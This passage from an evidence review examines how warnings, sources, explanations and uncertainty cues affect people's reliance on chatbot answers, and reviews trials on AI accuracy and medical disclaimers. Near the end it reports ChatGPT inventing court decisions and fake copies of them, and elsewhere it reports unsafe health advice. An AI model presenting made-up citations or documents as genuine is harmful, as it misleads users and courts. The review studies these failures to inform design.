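| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when nothing came with them, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong.

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong ones by 4.6. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, explanations improve decisions unless more than about 70% of answers are false. If 10% are false, explanations do net harm only when accepting a false answer is more than 20 times as bad as missing a right one. By this break-even arithmetic, most systems should give explanations, although Kim and colleagues reasonably treat the increased reliance on both right and wrong answers as a danger. People who know more about the subject would probably gain less from explanations.

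Sources did better. With or without an explanation, they raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones, so they are worth having at any error rate. But when answers came with both sources and an explanation, as they do in most chatbots, people still accepted 76.9% of the wrong ones, about as many as when answers came with neither.

Showing only the links, without the explanation, would reduce overreliance further, but it would also make users miss some right answers. If accepting a false answer is as harmful as missing a right one, links alone are better only when more than about 43% of answers are false. If 10% of answers are false, links alone are better when accepting a false answer is at least seven times as harmful as missing a right one, which could easily be true of a question about medication.

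The links in this experiment were all real and relevant, and the pages they led to were mostly accurate. Links in actual products are often worse, as Oumi's analysis of Google's AI Overviews found. Kim and colleagues warn that poor links could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, which gave people an unplanned clue to the error. One put Brazil's share of South America's population at more than two-thirds, but gave populations of around 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference may partly reflect the questions themselves.

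Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find contradictions and highlight them for the reader. Developers could also use such software to have the model correct the answer before anyone sees it. If better models contradict themselves less often, their remaining errors will lack this clue, and users may accept more of them.

### Telling users where a system is weak

A developer may know that a system does badly on certain kinds of question without knowing which answers are wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested whether it helps to tell users about such weak spots. They recruited 225 people to spot fake hotel reviews, label satellite images or identify birds. Some worked alone, and others had an AI described to them as 90% accurate, although it was right on only 22 of the 30 items each person saw. In each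 task the AI had two weak spots, where it was right 40% and 20% of the time. On those items, some participants also saw a note about how often the AI was right.

On reviews and birds, people with the AI and these notes did significantly better than people with no AI, but not significantly better than people with the AI alone. The notes significantly improved results on the affected items for only one of the six weak spots, telling red-bellied woodpeckers from red-headed ones. People with no AI could also tell these birds apart, so the notes seem to have helped by giving participants a reason to trust their own judgment. These results are more modest than Blanchard and colleagues' claim that the notes helped people check errors and rely on the AI appropriately across three domains.

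People may make little use of such a note, as the fake reviews show. There were only two possible answers, so people who knew the AI was right on 20% of a certain kind of review could have scored 80% on that kind by always choosing the opposite of its answer. The notes made no significant difference there, but with about 25 people in each group, the study could detect only large effects.

### A button that checks the answer

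The system can also offer to check its replies for the user. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar with 477 people. Participants, who believed they were helping to test a health assistant, each sent it a question from a list and received false information, such as a claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy. One version of the assistant showed a small warning icon, one had an optional button for checking whether evidence supported the reply, one required users to press the button before continuing, and one had none of these.

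Nearly half of those with the optional button used it. Trust in the system fell only among people who pressed a button, not among those who saw only the icon. People who checked were also less likely to accept the false claims. Where checking was optional, this may partly be because sceptical people were more likely to check. All the replies were false, so the experiment can't show whether the button would have reassured people about true ones. The icon's failure to lower trust is consistent with the weak results of general warnings.

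### Do cues work by making checking cheaper?

Blanchard and colleagues think sources work because they reduce the effort of checking, whereas explanations can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to evaluate. They acknowledge that existing research suggests this but has not tested it. A proper test would give everyone the same cue and vary only how long it takes to check the answer, and none of these experiments did that.

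Some results fit the idea that effort affects whether people check. Nearly half of Liao and Sundar's participants used a button that did the checking for them. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, checking meant opening web pages and reading them. Participants opened a link in only about a quarter of cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. The two experiments differed in many other ways, but people may well have been responding to the effort involved.

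Ignoring the links may have been sensible, since participants received a flat fee and nothing important depended on their answers to questions such as the population of Brazil. Participants who opened a link took about a minute longer and got 60.1% of their answers right, compared with 49.2% when links were available but unopened. If reading the sources caused the whole difference, each additional right answer took more than nine extra minutes.

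But easier checking can't explain the whole effect of sources. On questions the chatbot got wrong, people without sources were right 19.5% of the time. With sources, they were right 37.0% of the time if they opened one and 24.2% if they didn't. Most people didn't, so this group accounts for nearly half of the overall improvement. This split is rough, since people who open links may differ from those who don't. Some people who didn't open a link may still have learned something from it, as one participant in the medical experiment did by comparing link titles with the AI's answer.

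Stated doubt and highlighting work differently from the other cues, since neither made searches faster. The vehicle buyers could have repeated their queries just as easily without the red numbers, but the highlighting gave them a reason to think that checking again would be useful. In Lijo's model, where a worker keeps checking until another minute is no longer worth it, the highlighting is like raising the worker's estimate of the chance of an error.

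People can also miss errors when a check is easy. When the AI's answer was wrong, 63% of people who opened a source still ended up with the wrong answer. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*. They recorded the clicks, scrolling and keystrokes of 77 people who used a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarise an article and plan a trip. The researchers had planted plausible falsehoods in the chatbot's replies.

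Participants who let few falsehoods into their work tended to read the task carefully at the start. They worked more independently once they had verified a reply, and often edited text after pasting it. Those who let many through tended to skip the initial reading, copy whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's replies. Some were sceptical of a reply and tried to check it by asking follow-up questions, but they asked the same chatbot that had made the error and then accepted the falsehood.

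These are correlations, so teaching people to edit what they paste wouldn't necessarily make them more careful. But the pattern helps explain why the experiments with cues had such different results. Doubt improved decisions when people could search for themselves, and highlighting improved them when a second query returned the correct information. When people couldn't look anything up, as with the multiple-choice questions used by Steyvers and colleagues, better-placed doubt didn't make their answers more accurate. Having a reason to check and a good place to look both seem to matter more than saving a little time.

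### Missed errors and false alarms

Like semantic entropy, a cue based on the model's confidence misses confident errors. This problem did not arise in the highlighting experiment because the researchers gave the wrong measurements low confidence. In real use, wrong numbers with high confidence would appear in green. Adding green to the red highlighting brought no clear benefit, so marking only doubtful numbers seems safer.

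The opposite mistake is a false alarm, which makes people doubt something true. In the medical experiment, impersonal doubt cut acceptance of right answers from 94.8% to 83.1%. In a trial by DeVerna and colleagues, 2,159 participants judged news headlines with the help of fact-checks from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. When ChatGPT wrongly labelled a true headline as false, people believed the headline less.

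A developer can reduce false alarms by flagging fewer answers, but the cue then misses more errors. Semantic entropy has an average AUROC of 0.79. Yona and colleagues cite the same figure as the best that GPT-4 achieved on medical questions. The following table shows what a detector with that AUROC could do, assuming that its scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

| Right answers flagged | False answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that are false, if 10% of all answers are | The same, if 5% of all answers are |
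|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 31% | 41% | 24% |
| 10% | 44% | 33% | 19% |
| 20% | 62% | 26% | 14% |

First-person doubt has a break-even rate of about 26%, so it would help at the two stricter settings if 10% of answers were false. If 5% were false, it would do slightly more harm than good at all three settings. So when a developer makes a model more accurate, the detector must improve too, or its warnings will lose their value. This matters less when the stakes are high. If accepting a false answer is ten times as bad as missing a right one, the break-even rate falls to about 3%, and the doubt is worth stating in every case.

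Even then, most of the false answers may carry no cue to prompt the user to check them. At the middle setting, 56 out of every 100 false answers go unmarked, and these are likely to be the ones on which the model is most confident.

Liu and colleagues propose basing warnings on the user's behaviour instead. An interface could show a warning when someone pastes a long reply without reading it, however confident the model is. This would allow warnings about confident errors, but they would appear whether or not the pasted text was false. Where a system is usually right, most of them would interrupt people who were copying something true.

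### One signal, two uses

Once developers have a signal of likely errors, they must choose between showing the doubtful answer with a warning and withholding it.

The medical experiment allows a rough comparison. If 100 of 1,000 answers are false, a detector at the middle setting in the table flags 44 false answers and 90 right ones. If people respond to first-person doubt as they did in the experiment, stating such doubt about the flagged answers would stop them from accepting about four false answers and about three right ones.

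Suppose the system withholds all 134 answers instead, and people do as well on those questions as the group with no AI, nearly all of whom searched the internet. They would avoid about nine errors they would have accepted from the system, but get about 13 questions wrong that it would have helped them get right. Abstention is then better if accepting a false answer is at least about twice as harmful as missing a right one. If the difference in harm is smaller, stated doubt is better. The case for stated doubt would be stronger if people wouldn't bother to search, and the case for abstention would be stronger if they had a reliable source close at hand.

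A better detector would improve both options, and the model's developer must do much of the work of building one. Companies that build products on someone else's model may not have access to the signal a detector needs. Spatharioti and colleagues had to go back from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3 for their highlighting experiment because GPT-3.5's probabilities were not available.

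## Experiments in which the AI's own accuracy varies

Most of the experiments with warnings and cues gave everyone an AI with the same error rate. They show how warnings and cues affect people's decisions with a given system, but not whether people would decide better with a more accurate one. To test that, researchers have to give some people more accurate advice than others.

The trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan that NEJM Clinician summarises varied the AI's accuracy by inserting errors into three of the six GPT-4o suggestions that one group could consult. The physicians had 75 minutes for six cases and could ignore the suggestions, but about 70% consulted them. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the average score for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted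 difference of 14 percentage points. The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively.

If the flawed advice had no effect in the three cases without errors, it lowered the physicians' scores by about 28 points in each of the other three. Experience reduces this harm but doesn't prevent it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

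So removing errors from advice clearly helps, but an AI that is wrong half the time is a poor comparison for most real products. If the physicians' loss scaled with the error rate, cutting errors from 10% to 5% of cases would raise their average score by only 1.4 points, and that gain could disappear if people became less careful.

### When better advice gets less attention

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua argues that a more accurate AI can make the final decisions worse. The argument starts with a recruiter who must accept or reject a candidate. An AI gives the candidate a score, s, between 0 and 1, and its precision is a. When a is 1, the score contains no information. As a rises, good candidates score closer to 1 and bad ones closer to 0. If a share p of all candidates are good, then

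odds that the candidate is good = p / (1 − p) × (s / (1 − s))^(a − 1)

The recruiter can act on these odds or examine the application at a cost C and learn the truth. Examining it is worthwhile only if the chance that the AI is wrong is at least C. A more precise AI produces more extreme odds, so the recruiter examines fewer applications and misses the AI's errors in the rest.

Suppose half the candidates are good, and examining an application costs a tenth of the value of a right decision. Dell'Acqua's equations then give these results:

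| AI's accuracy on its own | Applications the recruiter examines | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 100% | 0 |
| 75% | 80% | 10 |
| 87.5% | 41% | 16 |
| 94% | 20% | 11 |
| 97% | 10% | 7 |

As the AI becomes more accurate, wrong decisions rise at first and then fall. Raising its accuracy from 75% to 87.5% adds six wrong decisions per thousand but roughly halves the recruiter's work. The recruiter is better off overall, though a rejected candidate might not be.

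The zero in the top row comes from the assumption that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that this is unrealistic and expects the basic tension to remain without it. The same assumption also implies that people who underestimate the AI never make worse decisions as a result. Like Lijo's model, Dell'Acqua's leaves out the correct advice that distrustful people reject.

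To test the theory, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, who charged about $40 an hour on average and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each judged 44 job applications on mathematical ability alone. The applications came from an international skills survey that had tested people's maths, so the right decisions were known. Some recruiters had no AI, and others had one that was right about 75%, 85% or almost 100% of the time. Those with an AI were told its accuracy in their instructions and could try it out with feedback before the 32 applications that counted. The results are adjusted for differences between recruiters and exclude 19 who failed an attention check.

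| AI's accuracy | AI's advice followed | Seconds per application | Right decisions | Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 20.2 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| 75% | 53% | 30.2 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| 85% | 74% | 18.8 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Almost 100% | 85% | 18.8 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 85% AI spent much less time on each application than those with the 75% AI. Their decisions were also about one point less accurate, but that gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). The evidence that the 75% AI led to better decisions comes from the last column, which also accounts for recruiters' confidence, and where the difference is only borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments).

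The time figures don't quite fit the title either. Recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, while the 75% AI made people work 50% longer, perhaps because they were trying to decide when to believe it. More experienced recruiters accounted for much of the benefit from the 75% AI.

Dell'Acqua concludes that recruiters followed the better AI too readily. Yet a recruiter who copied all its recommendations would have been right about 85% of the time, ten percentage points more than the recruiters who used it. Recruiters overruled even an almost perfect AI in about 15% of cases. They may have paid too little attention to notice the AI's mistakes, but they lost more accuracy by overruling it when it was right.

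Scoring résumés is more like reviewing a long series of AI drafts with little time for each than like asking a chatbot about a refund. The recruiters could reach the right decision 72% of the time on their own, knew the AI's error rate, and saw only a yes-or-no recommendation with no fluent explanation. Someone asking about an unfamiliar policy has much less knowledge to check the answer against, so extra attention would probably catch fewer errors. The experiment is a good reason to measure people's effort when a company improves its AI, but a very weak reason to choose a less accurate AI.

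### Deciding which cases need a person

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, also found that people make less effort when an AI's answer seems confident, but in their experiment better information still led to better decisions. They asked 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. For each of 30 statements, participants saw a probability from GPT-4o, which had no internet access. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct judgement, plus a chance to win $20.

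People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it a 50% probability. Even so, Agarwal and colleagues found a roughly U-shaped curve when they plotted people's accuracy against the AI's probability, with the lowest accuracy where the AI was unsure. This means that a more informative AI should improve people's decisions.

By their estimates, people who see a 57% probability that a statement is true judge about 64% of such statements correctly. If a better AI could divide those statements into a group with a 24% chance of being true and a group with an 81% chance, people would judge 73% of the first group and 79% of the second correctly, or about 76% overall. They might make less effort, but the better information would more than make up for it.

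People with the AI judged 73.5% of statements correctly, hardly more than the 73.3% GPT-4o would have got right alone. But how they compared with the AI varied greatly with the probability it gave. When it gave 50%, people were right 62% of the time, well above chance. When it gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to accept its verdict. They fell short mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, rather than because they distrusted the AI. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true.

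The best policy was therefore to let the AI decide the cases it was sure about and pass the others to people. The researchers predicted the accuracy of several policies and then tested them on new participants:

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without help from the AI | 67.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 73.5% |
| The AI when confident, people without its help otherwise | 74.8% |
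| The AI when confident, people with its probability otherwise | 75.1% |

For the policies tested, the results came within 1.6 percentage points of the predictions. Showing people the AI's probability was very useful when they had to decide every case. Once the AI handled the cases it was confident about, showing the probability added almost nothing, because a probability near 50% doesn't help people much.

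A chatbot user normally decides what to do with every answer, so a company can't copy this policy exactly. An airline might come closest by letting its chatbot answer when its confidence is high and transferring other customers to an employee. This would protect customers only if the chatbot's confidence was well calibrated on questions about that airline's policies.

Agarwal and colleagues also estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would still send some statements to people, though far fewer, and the combination would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. This estimate assumes that people respond to a stated 70% the same way regardless of the AI's overall accuracy. That assumption worked well within a single session, but months of accurate answers could change how people respond.

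### Seeing errors before choosing to use the AI

Some people avoid errors by not using the AI at all. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested how much this decision depends on the errors people have seen, in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. Their 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on more diagrams, which would earn them 50 cents for each correct one. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool, so the best strategy was to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

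| Error rate participants saw | Average bid | Value of the chance if the error rate stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 30% | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 50% | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More errors led to lower bids, but the bids changed much less than the tool's performance did. People who had seen the tool succeed nine times out of ten bid only six cents more than those who had seen it succeed five times out of ten. Participants also had to write the tool's instructions, so some may have bid low because they doubted their own ability. If use rose in proportion to the bids, cutting the error rate from 50% to 10% would increase use by 29%, and people would still run into about 74% fewer failures.

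The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, because a tool that fails at simple things seems unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, and the difference was not significant. The result is relevant to language models, which can fail on questions that people find simple. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind such failures if the pattern is clear. The pattern was clear in this experiment because participants saw whether the tool got each diagram right and then saw a summary of the results. But a chatbot user who never discovers that an answer is false has no reason to value the chatbot less.

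### A good model with a poor result

A better model can also fail to help because its accuracy doesn't carry over to the user's decisions. The clearest example is the medical study by Bean and colleagues, in which models alone identified the relevant conditions far more often than the people using them did. Blanchard and colleagues report that participants also had to choose what care to seek, and that the models alone chose appropriately in 56.3% of cases, compared with fewer than 44.2% for their users. Here too, people with a model did no better than people using their ordinary resources.

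The researchers gave the models the whole written scenario when testing them alone. A person has to decide which symptoms to mention, and the model's reply depends on that choice. The reply may list the right condition among several others, or the user may not follow its advice. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the gap to a breakdown in this interaction and not only to model errors, but the overall scores don't show how much accuracy was lost at each step.

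The models missed the relevant conditions in only 5.1% of cases, while their users missed them in more than 65%. Correcting all of the models' errors alone would therefore have left most of the users' failures in place. The models had more room for improvement on the choice of care, where they were wrong in 43.7% of cases.

The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which are now old. A current model might do better in these conversations by asking about missing symptoms or stating its main conclusion more clearly. A test that supplies the full scenario and scores the answer wouldn't detect these improvements to the model.

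### How much help for the user adds

Two experiments allow a rough comparison of the benefit of a cue with the benefit of good advice. In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making* (2023), Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues asked 445 people to make yes-or-no predictions from short descriptions, such as whether a student would pass a class. One group had no AI, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third also saw how uncertain that prediction was. The AI was right about 76% to 88% of the time, depending on what it was predicting.

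Predictions greatly improved people's accuracy, and displaying the uncertainty improved it a little more, though this extra gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). The test statistics were 9.91 for the first gain and 2.36 for the second. Because the groups were about the same size, this implies that the uncertainty display added about a quarter as much as the prediction. In a further experiment with 600 people, the style of the display made no detectable difference.

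A real system would probably achieve less, because Marusich and colleagues used the true answers to make sure the displayed uncertainty was of high quality. They say that using their method without those answers would be "reckless and naive". Even so, only seven of the 148 people who saw the uncertainty were more accurate than the AI, so the other 141 would have done at least as well by copying its every prediction.

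Qazi, Ali and colleagues, who ran the trial of 44 physicians, later tested a cue that doesn't require anyone to know the true answer. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), they gave 72 physicians six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. For everyone, three of the six suggestions contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a traffic light with a numerical rating for each suggestion. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

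That is about half the 14-point gain that the earlier trial found from removing the errors altogether. The comparison is rough, because the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different physicians, and the confidence interval is wide. The result is still encouraging for answer-specific cues, since the physicians could use their own knowledge once a light drew their attention to a suspicious answer.

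But the researchers had put the errors in deliberately, so there was no particular reason for the three rating models to share them. The ratings would probably be less useful against false facts that several models have learned.

### Changing the accuracy and informing the user

*The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) varied both the AI's accuracy and the help people received with it, which none of the previous experiments did. Its 545 participants read transcripts of an old American television game in which three contestants all claimed to be the same person, and guessed which one was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess and could keep their own or switch. A correct final guess on a randomly chosen transcript earned them $3.

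The researchers chose five of GPT-4's guesses to show each person, so that one, two or three were right. Half the participants learned how many were right before deciding whether to switch. The table compares participants' accuracy before and after they saw the guesses.

| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it | Guesses switched to the AI's | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
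| 20% | No | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| 20% | Yes | 14% | 25% | 25% |
| 40% | No | 24% | 40% | 38% |
| 40% | Yes | 17% | 42% | 44% |
| 60% | No | 25% | 38% | 48% |
| 60% | Yes | 23% | 36% | 46% |

With the 60% AI, people gained about ten points whether or not they knew how good it was. With the 20% AI, they lost five points if they didn't know its accuracy and nothing if they did. On average, participants expected the AI to get about three of the five right, which seems to be why knowing its accuracy helped only when the AI was worse than they expected.

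Raising the AI's accuracy from 20% to 60% added about 15 points to the change from people's first guesses when its accuracy was secret and ten when it was disclosed. Disclosing the accuracy added about five points with the worst AI and nothing with the best. Each measure therefore helped less when the other was in place, and improving the AI helped more than disclosing its accuracy.

Two things weaken these comparisons. With the 20% AI, people who knew its accuracy avoided a loss, but they finished no higher than people who didn't know it. They had started six points lower by chance, so they had fewer right guesses to lose. Each version of the AI also had its own five transcripts, which may explain some of the difference between versions.

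Participants also got much better information than a normal warning gives, because they learned how many of the five guesses in front of them were right. No developer can tell users that about real answers. An AI that is right 20% of the time is also worth ignoring when random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A notice under a modern chatbot is more like disclosing the accuracy of the 60% AI, which made no difference, unless users seriously overestimate the chatbot.

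*Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (Zhu, Chang and Kuik, 2025) describes a very small experiment with warnings closer to those on real products. Eighteen people took a history quiz with answers from a chatbot that could look things up in a textbook. Six of the 18 answers were true, six contained subtle errors or biased wording, and six were plainly false. One group saw no warning, another saw a standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, and a third saw warnings that described the problem in each answer.

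| Warning | Quiz accuracy, true answers | Quiz accuracy, subtle errors | Quiz accuracy, plain errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 64% | 56% |
| Standard notice | 97% | 81% | 69% |
| Specific warning | 100% | 89% | 81% |

Both warnings seemed to help with false answers, and the specific ones helped more. The standard notice did almost no harm on true answers, since the drop from 100% to 97% was one wrong response out of 36. But with only six people in each group, one participant who knew a lot of American history could have changed the result considerably. The pilot shows how warnings affect true and false answers, but because everyone saw the same mix of the two, it can't show whether warnings work less well when errors become rarer.

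Some participants found the warnings confusing, and one asked why the system couldn't give the right answer if it knew enough to warn them. Zhu and colleagues want people to think critically. That may be a reason to let pupils find an error themselves, but it hardly applies to an airline's customers.

### The trial that would settle the matter

A company choosing between a better model and a warning needs to know what each achieves alone, and whether the warning still works after the model improves. A trial could test this by randomly assigning people to four groups, using an assistant with a 10% or 5% error rate, with or without a warning. Travel agents who use an assistant to answer questions about fares would be suitable participants, because the answers could be checked against written rules and supervisors could correct wrong decisions before they cost a customer money.

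Researchers should draw the false answers for both error rates from the same collection, taken from real systems. Otherwise the better AI's errors might be more or less convincing as well as less frequent. The agents should be free to look up the rules, and the software should record when they do. If researchers also asked the agents how likely a few of the answers were to be wrong, they could tell at which step a notice failed. They should ask rarely, because the question also acts as a warning.

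The main outcome should be the total loss from people's decisions, counting both the false answers they act on and the correct ones they reject. Researchers would have to decide before the trial how much worse one kind of mistake is than the other. Time spent checking should be a separate outcome, to show whether a warning prevents a few errors by slowing everyone down.

The central estimate is the interaction, which is how much the notice's effect changes when the error rate falls:

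interaction = (r₁₀ − r₁₀,notice) − (r₅ − r₅,notice)

As before, r is the share of false answers that people act on, and the subscript is the error rate in percent. Suppose the notice lowers this share from 80% to 60% when one answer in ten is false, but only from 80% to 70% when one in 20 is. The interaction is then ten percentage points. Per 1,000 answers, the notice would prevent five harmful acts with the better system, rather than the ten it would prevent with no interaction. Comparing r₅ with r₁₀ would show separately whether people without a notice become complacent when the system is more accurate.

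Detecting a ten-point interaction with 80% probability would take about 600 false answers in each group, or 12,000 answers at a 5% error rate, if every response were independent. With 500 agents in each group and two questions each per working day, each group would see 20,000 answers every four weeks, of which at least 1,000 would be false. That leaves some allowance for agents who drop out and for similarity among each person's responses.

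The trial should last at least 12 weeks so that researchers can compare the first four weeks with the last four and see whether the notice's effect fades. They could also add two groups that see an answer-specific cue, one at each error rate, to test whether a cue keeps its effect longer than a notice. The cue should come from a detector that a company could use, with its false alarms and missed errors left in.

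## Real use, courts and regulators

Until someone runs such a trial, the evidence from outside the laboratory consists of records of chatbot use and decisions about who pays when an answer is false.

### Have chatbots dropped their medical disclaimers?

Some chatbots used to tell people who asked health questions that the chatbot was not a doctor. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) found that newer ones hardly ever do. Between February and April 2025, the researchers put 500 common patient questions to 17 language models released from 2022 onwards, asking each question three times. They counted a disclaimer only when a reply explicitly said that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice.

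| Year of the models | Models tested | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 3 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 9 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 4 | 0.97% |

Because the researchers tested every model in 2025, the table compares generations of models, not what users saw each year. It also makes the decline look smoother than it was. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the only model from 2022. Among the nine models from 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers. If the 2024 average counts all nine equally, the other eight averaged only about 1.3%, so most developers' models had nearly stopped giving disclaimers by then.

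The comparison within one company is more convincing. The disclaimer rate for OpenAI's models fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 16.5% for GPT-4, 14.7% for GPT-4 Turbo and zero for GPT-4.5. Sharma and colleagues also asked models to interpret medical images. Three successive versions of GPT-4o, all from 2024, gave disclaimers for 11.7%, 1.7% and 0% of mammograms.

The headline figure for images is less reliable. The paper reports that the average share of images given disclaimers fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. But it also reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash gave disclaimers for 26.9% of mammograms, 68.8% of chest X-rays and 26.0% of skin images. Even if the other three models gave few or none, the 2025 average should be about 10%, which is still a large fall but does not mean that disclaimers had disappeared.

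The old disclaimers were also mostly missing where people most needed them. GPT-3.5 Turbo included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, but only 13.7% of those about emergencies and 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions.

Several explanations for the decline are plausible, but Sharma and colleagues can't tell which is right because developers don't publish how their safety features work. One comes from Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher quoted in O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, who thinks companies may be trying to win trust, because people who worry less about false medical advice will use the product more.

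Another possible explanation is that more accurate models need fewer disclaimers. Among the image models, those with more accurate diagnoses gave fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). By the break-even formula, a developer with a more accurate model would have some reason to drop a blunt warning. But newer models differ from older ones in many ways, so the correlation doesn't show that accuracy was the reason.

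Models may also now express caution in different words. Sharma and colleagues deliberately didn't count advice to see a doctor, but Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues counted it in *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026). In July 2025 they gave four models 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms. About 99% of the answers contained a disclaimer or advice to see a professional, and 97% contained the advice. Grok 3 was tested in both studies. It never gave a disclaimer in the first, but in the second it plainly told the patient to see a doctor, sometimes urgently, in 89% of its answers.

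The two sets of questions differed, since many in the first study were short searches about drugs or test results. More recently, *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of caution in the same 35,055 answers about mental health from 41 models. About 85% advised seeing a professional and 11% said the model wasn't qualified, with no clear pattern across generations of models. Models may give fewer warnings when they answer questions about images. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a 2026 study of advice on back pain, found health disclaimers in 82.8% of answers to written questions and 28% of answers about images.

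All the studies that describe how they accessed the models used the developers' programming interfaces, which return only the model's reply. A person using the ChatGPT website would also see the fixed notice under the chat window. So the evidence shows that "I am not a doctor" largely disappeared from the models' own replies to medical questions, while advice to see a doctor remained common.

The second message is probably more useful to the user because it names somewhere to check. It can also vary with the question. In the study by Reis and colleagues, only 15 of the 213 urgent referrals went to patients whose symptoms two human raters had judged to be of low urgency. In 156 of the 160 answers about highly urgent symptoms, the model told the patient to see a doctor. This sort of cue reflects how much harm a mistake could do, regardless of whether the answer is false, which Reis and colleagues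 didn't assess. It can still be worth showing, since a warning is justified at a much lower error rate when the stakes are high. But nobody in these studies was deciding whether to see a doctor, and nearly every answer included the advice, so people may come to skip it.

### Health advice in real conversations

Questions written for a test can't show how often ordinary users get dangerous advice. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) came closer to measuring this by using ChatGPT histories donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, which included 15,555 conversations about health. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of each reply from 1 to 7, and the researchers gave each conversation the score of its worst reply. Most conversations scored well, but between 20.6% and 26.3%, depending on the country, scored 3 or less, which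 the researchers classed as high-risk. The failures involved both content, such as unsafe doses, and caution, such as missing safety warnings.

The share of high-risk conversations rose from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. The rise may not mean that the advice got worse. People may take harder questions to a model they find more capable. Longer conversations are also more likely to count as high-risk, because one bad reply is enough.

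In a second round of scoring, the judge also received what the user had revealed in earlier conversations, and the high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Advice to fast, for example, may be harmless to a healthy adult but dangerous to someone with an ulcer. In theory the user knows better than the developer how much harm a wrong answer could do, but here the user had often already told the system. A developer could use that history to change the answer or attach a warning to it, whereas a notice that is the same for everyone cannot take the history into account.

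The scores measure risk rather than actual harm. The logs don't show who took the dose or skipped the hospital visit, so a dangerous answer counts the same whether the user followed or ignored it.

### Warned lawyers who still don't check

Lawyers should be among the easiest people to protect with a warning, since they know how to look up a case and judges can fine them for failing to do so. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm in *Mata v. Avianca*. Their brief cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies, which ChatGPT had also written.

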